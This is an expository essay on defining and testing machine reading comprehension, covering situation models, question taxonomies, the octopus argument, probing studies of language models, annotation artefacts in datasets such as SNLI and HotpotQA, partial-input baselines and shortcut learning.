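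An experiment by Schramm and Mensink (2016) shows how two of these dimensions, time and causation, interact. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the stories from this line of research. Rob and Alisha are doing housework. In one version Rob "was washing" the dishes, and in the other he "washed" them. Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, there is a sudden loud noise, and the experimenters ask what caused it. People blamed the dishes significantly more often when Rob "was washing" them, although about a third still did when he "washed" them. The two versions differ only in the form of one verb, so readers must have used it to judge whether the washing was still going on when the noise came. The experiment supports the claims about time and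 causation but doesn't test the other three dimensions.

### Sorting reading skills by level

Sugawara and colleagues use the three levels to classify what a reading test should cover, as Messick's content aspect requires. At the surface level, a reader processes the grammar and meaning of single sentences, for example by identifying names and working out who did what to whom. At the textbase level, a reader connects sentences by finding what a pronoun refers to, following the causes and timing of events, and combining facts from several places. At the situation model level, a reader follows characters' goals and plans, grasps the theme and the author's attitude, and relates the text to things outside it, such as pictures.

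Their story of the princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep comes with one question for each level. "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the subject of the first sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" belongs to the textbase, because answering it properly means connecting one sentence with another. The question for the situation model is what would happen if the mother were not sleeping. The princess would soon be caught, but the passage doesn't describe this, so a reader has to understand why it mattered that the mother was asleep and then imagine a different course of events.

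The classification doesn't match Kintsch's exactly. Kintsch and Rawson put the organisation of a whole text into topics in the textbase, while Sugawara and colleagues put it in the situation model. They also place causal, temporal and spatial relations in the textbase, although these are among the dimensions that organise a situation model. They seem to divide the levels by scale, putting links between two sentences, such as a "because", in the textbase and links across the whole text, such as a plot, in the situation model. Test makers will therefore sometimes disagree about the level of a question. The level of a question also doesn't guarantee how anyone answers it. A program might guess that the princess would be caught because stories about escapes often mention being caught.

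This is why Sugawara and colleagues want questions whose answers depend on the particular text. One feature they single out is defeasibility, meaning that a reader can revise a situation model when new information arrives. If a later sentence reveals that the mother was only pretending to sleep because she wanted her daughter to escape, then the princess would not have been caught had her mother been openly awake. General knowledge about mothers and escapes gives the same answer for both versions, so only a reader who has taken in the new sentence will change the answer. Sugawara and colleagues propose asking the same question about several slightly different passages.

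The other feature is novelty, which Sugawara and colleagues illustrate with a question from the computer scientist Hector Levesque: "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Hardly anyone has read about a crocodile doing this, so a reader has to combine what they know about crocodiles with what they know about jumping fences. For Sugawara and colleagues, novelty is another reason to prefer fictional passages. But a question doesn't stay new for long once researchers discuss it in print, as they have with this one.

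Richter and Singer (2017) report evidence that readers often fail to revise their understanding when they should. A test of defeasibility therefore needs human scores on the same items. If most people miss a revision, a program that also misses it has not fallen short of human comprehension.

### Fixing the questions before choosing the texts

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) propose organising tests by what a reader should know about a text instead of by skill. They object that dataset makers look for difficult questions and hope that these will add up to a test of comprehension. Question writers rarely ask about what seems obvious to them, and exams for human readers have the same gap. But a program may lack this information, and a legal tool needs it to follow a client's account of an accident.

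Dunietz and colleagues therefore fix four groups of questions before choosing any story:

- Spatial questions ask where people, things and events are, and how they are positioned relative to each other.
- Temporal questions ask what happens, and in what order.
- Causal questions ask how events and states lead to others.
- Motivational questions ask how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions.

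They took these from earlier research by Zwaan and others on what people attend to in stories. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door when a visitor arrives, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back inside. A complete set of answers would include that Rover is in the house at the end and that it is still raining. It would also explain why he ran inside rather than staying where he was: he was outside, things that are outside get wet when it rains, running inside would prevent this, and most dogs prefer to stay dry. The phrase "rather than" specifies what the answer has to explain, since "Why did Rover run inside?" could also mean "Why did he run rather than walk?"

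To try this out, Dunietz and colleagues took two stories from RACE and wrote 201 multiple-choice questions, with an average of 5.1 options each. In one of the stories, a man tricks a Mr Green into driving him home by pretending to direct him to a hotel. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways, which gave 98 groups of questions. They counted a group as correct only if every answer in it was right. They tested XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored 81.75% on RACE itself after fine-tuning.

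| | XLNet | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| Groups of questions | 20% | 4% | 93% |

The group scores are the most informative. If XLNet had reliably known 37% of the information, it should have answered about 37% of the groups correctly. If its answers to two versions of a question had been unrelated, it would have got about 14% of the pairs right (0.37 × 0.37). Its score of 20% is much closer to 14%, which suggests that many of its correct answers depended on the wording of the question or its options.

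The experiment was small, with two stories and two human test-takers. The wrong options often reused words from the passage, especially words that appeared near those in the question. This may have made them harder to reject than the wrong options in RACE, so XLNet's drop from 81.75% to 37% may not be due only to a lack of information. The result cannot be applied to current models, which are far more capable.

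The four groups are easier to use as a specification than the skill levels, because they tell a question writer what to ask about any story. They also make gaps visible. But Dunietz and colleagues intend the groups as a minimum, and the groups leave out a story's message and how it resembles other stories. They also apply only to narratives, so they would be little help with an essay or a contract. A test maker could combine the two proposals by writing the spatial, temporal, causal and motivational questions for a story, then changing one event and asking them again.

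### Does a machine have to read as people do?

All of this comes from research on people, and a machine might answer the same questions without forming anything like a proposition or a situation model. Basing a machine's test on a theory of human reading may therefore seem wrong.

Sugawara and colleagues reply that they use the psychology to specify what a reader should be able to do with a text, and that a machine need not do it the way humans do. Similarly, an arithmetic test can require correct sums without requiring anyone to carry digits in a particular way. The princess question has the same answer whether a system pictures the tower or calculates with word statistics.

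This reply seems right about which questions to ask, but it is harder to reconcile with their demand for substantive validity, which requires evidence that a program solved an item by the intended process. If any mechanism will do, it is unclear why the process matters. The best answer is probably that the intended process can be described loosely. The program's answer should depend on the events in the story and change when the relevant ones do. Many mechanisms could meet this condition, but picking the only place named in the passage would not.

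The objection does have some force for choosing test items. Psychologists study the points on which human readers differ or struggle, and a machine may struggle with other things. A school exam doesn't need to check whether pupils know that a dog who has run inside is no longer in the yard. Dunietz and colleagues include such questions because they can't take this for granted in a machine.

### Can a system understand from text alone?

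The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more fundamental objection in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve by using them. On this view, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent. A system trained only on text has access only to the expressions, so by this definition it cannot learn what they mean.

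Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) discuss at length in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk may go well. But if A asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off an angry bear with sticks, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never connected these words to anything in the world.

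Sugawara and Tsugita make three objections to the octopus test. First, it doesn't show clearly what it measures, since understanding takes many forms and a poor conversation partner may still understand language. Second, failing the test doesn't show a lack of understanding, even if passing might be enough to show understanding. Third, nobody has proved that the octopus must fail. If enough people have written about sticks and bears, the octopus might produce useful advice, and a human in B's position might well have none to offer.

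Sugawara and Tsugita propose a different definition, based on the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's reading of Alan Turing. They treat understanding as a property that depends on how people respond to a thing, just as, on a simple theory of colour, something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Under their definition, a system understands language under a certain condition if and only if an average observer, having seen its performance on a test under that condition, considers it sufficiently probable that the system understands. The condition specifies such things as the skill, task, type of text and intended use. So a system might understand short news reports well enough to answer factual questions about them, without anyone having to decide whether it understands language in general.

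The definition makes claims about understanding more modest and easier to test. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who could answer that observers are sometimes wrong. It is also circular, because the observer estimates the probability that the system understands, and the definition leaves "understands" undefined. Sugawara and Tsugita accept this and let the people with an interest in the result define understanding for their own purposes. The observer still has to know whether the test is good evidence, so the question of construct validity remains. Sugawara and Tsugita offer a 16-question checklist for it.

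Both sides agree that reading connects words to something beyond them. Kintsch and Rawson note that situation models often include images, emotions and personal experience, and Sugawara and colleagues want tests that relate texts to pictures. The octopus argument applies to systems trained only on text, whereas many current models also learn from images. But even for a text-only system, it is an empirical question whether its answers reflect the situation a text describes.

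### Looking for situation models in language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have investigated this question. They mostly used fairly small models with public parameters, often because the researchers needed access to the models' internal states or earlier stages of their training. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

De Langis and colleagues gave seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, 16 stories like the one about Rob and the dishes, with 30 variations of each prompt. In one task, the models judged whether a statement was true of the story. After "Lena ran down the stairs", both models and people accepted "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time. "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she arrived, and the researchers counted "Lena not downstairs" as true. People agreed 71% of the time and the models only 18%. The models did poorly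 on such sentences even without the surrounding story. However, the answer key is debatable, since a reader might reasonably assume that Lena had reached the bottom by the end, as some participants apparently did.

When asked what had caused the loud noise, the models, like people, chose the first event more often when it was described as ongoing. Most models did so considerably less often than people, but larger models came closer to the human pattern. This is some evidence that the form of the verb affected how the models connected events. However, a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on another, which would be surprising if all its answers came from a single coherent representation of the story.

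Psychologists also test comprehension with contradictions. In a 1993 experiment, Albrecht and O'Brien had people read stories such as one in which Mary, a vegetarian, later orders a cheeseburger. Readers noticed the conflict immediately, even though the sentence fitted the ones just before it, so they must have been comparing it with what they had learned about Mary earlier. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested six language models on 25 pairs of such stories, each pair made up of a coherent and an incoherent version.

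The models' internal states differed clearly between the two versions. A simple classifier trained on each model's activations at the end of the critical sentence identified the incoherent version with 80% to 96% accuracy. At the end of the story, accuracy was only 60% to 82%. The models' own ratings distinguished the versions much less clearly. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Llama 3.1 70B showed the largest difference, giving the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61.

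So information about the contradiction was present in the models, but it had little effect on most of their ratings. The researchers point out that the classifier may have detected surprise rather than contradiction, since an event can be unexpected and still make sense. They also found that the models were more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to behaviour that clashed with a character's traits. They suggest that people show no such difference, but their evidence is weak because they compared only people's overall reading times for the two kinds of story, not how much a contradiction slowed people down in each.

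Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by switching off internal features of two small models. They chose features that were more active on texts with more story-like qualities, such as characters and sequences of events. Switching these off made the models worse at completing stories and answering questions about them than switching off random features did, but caused no comparable loss on elementary science questions. The features therefore seem to contribute to handling stories. But automatically generated descriptions of many of them mention only punctuation, so it would be premature to call them parts of a situation model.

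Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied how these abilities emerge by testing versions of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different stages of training. In one of their 192 passages, David puts some wine in the garage and leaves. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as continuations of "David thinks the wine is in the". Only a reader who keeps track of what David knows should prefer "garage". They also wrote 768 items about the plain facts, such as where an object was at the start and at the end, and who put it there.

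The largest OLMo 2 model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, learned to report where objects were before it learned to predict what David would believe, and it remained more accurate on locations. This order makes sense because a reader has to know where the wine is to see that David is mistaken. But the model could not reliably report who had first placed the object, and tended to name the character who had moved it later. The error remained when the researchers reworded these items to make them as similar as possible. The model also often preferred the old location when asked where Marta thought the wine was, although she had moved it herself.

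The word "thinks" explains part of this. When David was mistaken, the model's accuracy, averaged over the stages of training, was 67.5% if the last sentence contained "thinks" but only 29.5% if it described him going to get the wine. When David had watched Marta move the wine, the effect reversed, with 50.3% accuracy with "thinks" and 78.1% without it. The word seems to have made the model favour the old location regardless of what David knew. On a test that contained only mistaken characters and the word "thinks", the model would have appeared to follow beliefs. The researchers found the problem because they asked several questions about each situation and varied what the characters knew.

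## Annotation artefacts: answers given away by the way a test was made

If every character in those stories about moved objects had been mistaken, the object's first location would always have been the right answer. An annotation artefact is a regularity like this, which comes from the way people made a dataset and gives away its answers. It is a property of the dataset, so it exists even if no program uses it. The next section discusses whether programs do.

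Reading the items one at a time seldom reveals an artefact, because every item may be valid. "Nobody is outside", for example, contradicts a description of people in a park. The artefact becomes visible only when someone counts how often "nobody" appears with each label.

### How writing to order leaves clues

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, as they later did for MNLI, but every SNLI premise was a photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that workers found quick ways to write hypotheses, and that these habits left traces in the data.

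Some of the habits probably came from the instructions, which gave an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the corpus. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause, as in the example, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" that the caption neither supported nor ruled out.

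The easiest way to write a contradiction is to deny something, so words such as "no" and "nobody" are strong clues. Another easy way is to write that the people in the photo are sleeping, which contradicts almost anything else they might be doing. "Cat" is also a clue, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that "Nobody" occurred 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of the time in contradictions.

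Even the length of a hypothesis is a clue to its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer, presumably because the quickest way to write something true is to cut words from the caption.

### Labelling a hypothesis without its premise

Researchers use a partial-input baseline to measure how much such clues reveal. They delete part of every item in the training and test sets, then train and test a new model on what remains. In natural language inference, they delete the premise. Nobody can say whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a sentence they haven't seen, so the model should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

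Gururangan and colleagues used a simple text classifier based only on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a hypothesis. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processed the hypothesis as a sequence.

| | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

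Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI. This probably overstates the share of items with a usable clue, since random guessing would get a third of them right. If half of the items gave their answers away completely and a program guessed on the rest, it would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 67%. The same calculation puts the share at roughly 30% for MNLI. These figures are rough because most clues only make one answer more likely, but they are still very high for a task that should be impossible.

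Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, including eight in which nobody had written hypotheses to fit a label. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten, including four of those eight. On the other four, it did no better than that guess.

Artefacts can also arise when hypotheses are not written to order. In one dataset, each hypothesis was the premise with a word replaced, so "the way the system works" might become "the way the framework works" (entailed) or "the way the system creations" (not entailed). Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. In a sample of the model's correct answers, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others, so the model could have done well just by detecting bad grammar.

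Another dataset asks whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for a system that also read the premises (80.6%). But a reader who knows nothing about crowd workers' habits can tell that "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the model may be drawing on real knowledge of the world. Reading tests for people have the same weakness. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from world knowledge without the passage. With either kind of bias, the score shows little about reading. Better instructions may change how workers write, but they can't stop readers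 from using what they already know.

### When does a word give too much away?

In any real dataset, some words appear more often with one label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that separates chance from bias. They start from the strict assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language, and they call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in "an amazing waste of time" and would not judge a review by that word alone.

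With three equally common labels, each label should then go with a given word a third of the time. Let *n* be the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* the observed share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and *p₀* the expected share. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 200 of them are contradictions. Then *p̂* is 0.5 and *p₀* is 1/3. The standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667/400), or about 0.0236, and *z* is 0.167/0.0236, so the observed share is about seven standard errors above the expected one.

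SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a few will have a fairly large *z* by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, a cautious adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. This puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5, and the word in the example has a *z* clearly above that.

The number of occurrences matters as much as the share. If the word had occurred only 20 times, 10 of them in contradictions, *z* would be 1.6 and there would be no good evidence of bias. But a word that occurs 40,000 times exceeds the threshold with a share of just 34.5%. Gururangan and colleagues had looked for the words most unevenly distributed across labels, which misses common words with a slight bias. In SNLI, the words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". We would expect these words if workers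 had imitated "to catch a stick" and "There are animals outdoors".

Gardner and colleagues also use a simple model of how bias arises. A writer makes up items for a task with two labels, positive and negative, and at first uses a certain word equally often with both. The writer discards each negative item containing the word with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every positive item with the word, the writer therefore keeps 1 − *r* negative ones on average, so the positive share is 1/(2 − *r*). This is 50% if the writer discards nothing, 67% if *r* is one half, and 100% if *r* is 1. With three labels, the share is 1/(3 − 2*r*), so the word in the example is distributed as if writers had discarded half of the items that used it with the other two labels.

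The number of items doesn't appear in either formula, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias and only makes it easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all follow the same example in the instructions.

A high *z* is evidence that a bias exists, but the bias may be too small to help anyone answer an item, and a larger dataset will have more words with a high *z* without being any easier. The test's assumption is also too strict for some tasks. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it ("ate spaghetti with forks" or "with meatballs"). After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, because modern English hardly allows anything else. The test flags this combination, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an artefact.

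### Reading tests without the question or the passage

A reading item consists of a passage and a question, and a tester can remove either one. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this for five datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a question from a different passage. They then trained recent models on the altered data.

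| | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test takes 20 sentences from a story, removes a word from the next sentence, and offers ten candidates for the gap. Random guessing would get 10% right, but a model that was not given the story got about half right. The rest of a sentence usually shows which preposition it needs, and when the missing word was a preposition, another model did slightly better without the story (56.9%) than with it (55.2%).

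In Who-did-What, the task is to supply a name missing from one news report, and the passage is another article about the same events. Models got more than half of the answers right without seeing the question, while guessing among the 3.5 candidates offered on average would get roughly 29% right. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models had learned facts about particular people. The CNN dataset uses codes in place of names to prevent this, and there, models given only the question or only the passage scored much further below models given both.

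Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed, but its format partly explains why programs given only the question or only the passage score lower on it than on other tests. On a test with ten candidate answers, a weak clue that rules out half of them doubles the score from guessing. On SQuAD, a program has to pick one phrase from a whole paragraph, so ruling out half of the phrases still leaves it almost no chance of guessing correctly. A low score therefore shows that the question and the passage are both necessary, but not that the items are free of clues.

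These checks take little effort, and the makers of a dataset could run them before publishing it. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that many don't because conferences are more likely to accept papers that leave out unflattering results.

### "Multi-hop" questions that need one paragraph

Some datasets are meant to test multi-hop reasoning, the ability to combine facts from different texts. In HotpotQA, each question comes with the two paragraphs it was written for and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A program is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

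Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each paragraph separately and answers from the most promising one. Although it cannot combine paragraphs, its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard. They also gave graduate students 200 of the questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, as the bonobo question does. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4, and other students who were not shown one of the two necessary paragraphs still had 82.1.

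To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo case. Another 26 contained more information than was needed to find the answer. One of these asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded a certain company, but the company had only one founder. Eight were ordinary questions that could be answered from one sentence, and four had faulty or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things were better tests. The model did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

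Stronger distractors seemed to solve the problem only until the model was trained on them. When the researchers chose distractor paragraphs that their model was likely to pick, its F1 fell to 46.8. After training on items with these distractors, its F1 rose back to 60.1.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence on its own and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57% of HotpotQA questions and 66% of questions in WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset where a random choice would succeed on about 6%. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions can be answered from one sentence.

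WikiHop also had a more basic fault, which was that a model could do well without reading the documents. A model that saw only the question and the options got 59.7% right, while one published system that read the documents got 56.0%. If the question asks for someone's employer and only one option is an organisation, the model can choose it without reading anything. Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine wrong options to each question. Without any text, the model scored 68.0%, while a much more complex model that had the text scored 70.0%. They had picked the wrong options at random, and a careful test writer would choose better ones, but the result supports the suspicion that SQuAD's format hides clues that options would expose. Later datasets such as *MuSiQue* (2021) chained simple questions together to try to force models to combine facts.

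### Artefacts in the tests of large language models

All of these models had trained on the dataset's own items. Prompted models, which have not, can also beat a simple baseline without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, giving them only the answer options and 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a text. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have told them apart by style alone.

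Balepur and colleagues then looked for explanations. They tested whether the models had memorised the answer key by printing the correct answer next to all four letters and asking for the letter. Only a model that remembered the item could do well, and none did. They also showed the models one option at a time, to test whether some options sound right on their own. This usually produced lower scores than showing all four together, so the models seem to have compared the options, as a student might pick the one even number listed with three odd ones.

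Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as well as choosing from the options directly. In one sample from ARC, a set of school science questions, there were 43 cases where Llama 2 guessed an answerable question and reached the correct answer through it. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. Inferring the question is a more impressive ability than spotting the word "nobody", and they warn against dismissing it as a trick. But a test that a program can pass this way still measures something other than what its makers intended.

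Larger models were generally better at answering without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) extends the experiment to models that reason at length before answering. These models were also surprisingly accurate without the question, though reasoning raised this accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons. On school and college questions, they did much better when they saw the question. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, a few models, including GPT-5 Mini without reasoning, scored about the same with and without it. Those models may have relied entirely on clues in the options even when they saw the question, or the questions may have been so hard that seeing them helped little.

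Programs far simpler than a language model can also find artefacts. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on 19 benchmarks for language models. Its only inputs were the words and word pairs in each item, or measures of how readable the text was. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% correct. The classifier exceeded 0.2 on several benchmarks and was close to 0 on others. The evidence on whether language models used the same clues was inconclusive.

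Two audits from 2026 look at how test makers produce wrong or negative answers. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) blanks out the question, as others had done, but also replaces the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. The right answer should then be obvious, so if several models still miss it, the answer key may be wrong and a person should check the item.

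Fact-checking datasets test whether a model can tell if evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. Dataset makers can create items of the third kind by leaving the evidence blank, attaching an irrelevant passage, or finding a related passage that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on items with a fixed "no evidence" marker. It recognised new items of this kind perfectly. But it recognised none of the 54 items whose evidence people had confirmed was related but insufficient, and instead confidently classified the claims as supported or refuted. A model trained on irrelevant passages recognised 22% of these items, and one trained on related passages 69%. The marker was deliberately crude, but the experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on "not enough information" items just by detecting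 a blank.

The same fault has appeared in tests unrelated to reading comprehension. In some benchmarks, a system is given the record of an AI agent's failed task and must identify the step that caused the failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), rerunning the tasks confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures on τ-bench, a test of AI agents. The other labels followed a convention, which was usually to mark the step where the agent gave up. Where that convention dominates, a rule that always picks the last step almost always matches the label.

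### What a partial-input baseline can prove

When a partial-input baseline succeeds, it shows that a program can get those items right without the missing part, but other models may still get them right by using the full input. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it, success shows "that a cue exists, not that models use it". *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data, adds that a high score doesn't reveal what the cue is. It also doesn't show which items contain one, since some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses.

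A score near chance proves even less, because the model might just have been too weak to find the clues. Different models got different scores on SNLI, with 67.0% for the word-counting classifier, 69.0% for the neural network and 70.1% for a later model based on BERT.

Partial-input baselines cannot find some artefacts, however strong the model. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) illustrates this with an artificial dataset in which each premise has one of three code words added to it, each hypothesis has one of three others, and the two code words together determine the label.

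| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't predict the label from its code word. A model that sees both can use the two code words to get every item right without understanding either sentence.

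SNLI contains a natural clue of this sort. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A program needs both sentences to detect this overlap, but it can do so by comparing their words without understanding them.

Feng and colleagues looked for more such clues by giving the BERT-based model the hypothesis and one word of the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with the extra word the model solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". In the training data, children near cameras were usually smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradiction".

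Feng and colleagues attribute the whole gain to artefacts because they regard the extra word as useless to a human reader, which seems too strong. In another of their examples, the hypothesis was that a boy is playing with toys, and the extra word was "train", from a premise about a boy with a toy train. The train is part of what makes the hypothesis true, so some of the 4.5 points may have come from the model using a small piece of the evidence it was supposed to use.

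## Shortcuts: right answers reached by the wrong rule

A program that labels most SNLI pairs correctly may have compared the two sentences, or it may have used the dataset's many artefacts. To find out which, researchers have to study the program's decision rule, the relation between its inputs and its answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, where the intended rule would still work.

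In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore succeed by using at least three things: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned, because all three rules give the same answers on them. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned to use position. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

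Artefacts and shortcuts therefore need separate names. In SNLI, "nobody" appears only in contradictions, which is an artefact of the dataset. A program trained on SNLI may or may not have learned the corresponding shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears. Ho and colleagues instead define shortcuts as correlations in the data, so a partial-input baseline is enough to find one. Under the definition used by Geirhos and colleagues, someone also has to test the program.

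Memorisation differs from a shortcut because a stored answer to one item doesn't help a program answer another. Memorising the training items therefore doesn't raise a program's score on an i.i.d. test set of new items, though it can raise the score a great deal if the test items were in the training data. A shortcut works even on new items, as long as people wrote them in the same way as the training items, so researchers can use such items to tell the two apart.

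### Bias or knowledge?

It is harder to separate shortcuts from knowledge, because both let a program answer without the passage. Sugawara and colleagues, whose article applies Messick's aspects of validity to reading tests, argue that whether a pattern is a bias or knowledge depends on the domain in which it holds. The link between the word "sleeping" and the label "contradiction" holds only within one dataset, so it is an artefact. If a pattern holds across large collections of text, such as two words often occurring together, they call it a word-association bias. A pattern is common sense if it holds in everyday experience but has exceptions, such as that people who stand in the rain get wet. It is factual knowledge if it has no exceptions in the real world.

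The SQuAD question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" is a hard case for this argument. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave a program the passage but only the first word of the question. It still returned the correct answer, "November 2014", the only date in the passage. The program seems to have used the fact that "when" questions are answered with a time. This fact holds throughout English and every competent reader relies on it, so it is knowledge by the domain criterion. But nobody would say that a program that sees only the word "when" has understood a question about hackers.

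The criterion can handle this case if it covers every regularity the rule depends on. The program also needed the passage to contain only one date, which is true of this passage but not of texts in general. Suppose someone added that the studio had bought a new e-mail system in 2012. "When" would mean the same, and a reader would still answer "November 2014", but the program would have two dates and no basis for choosing between them.

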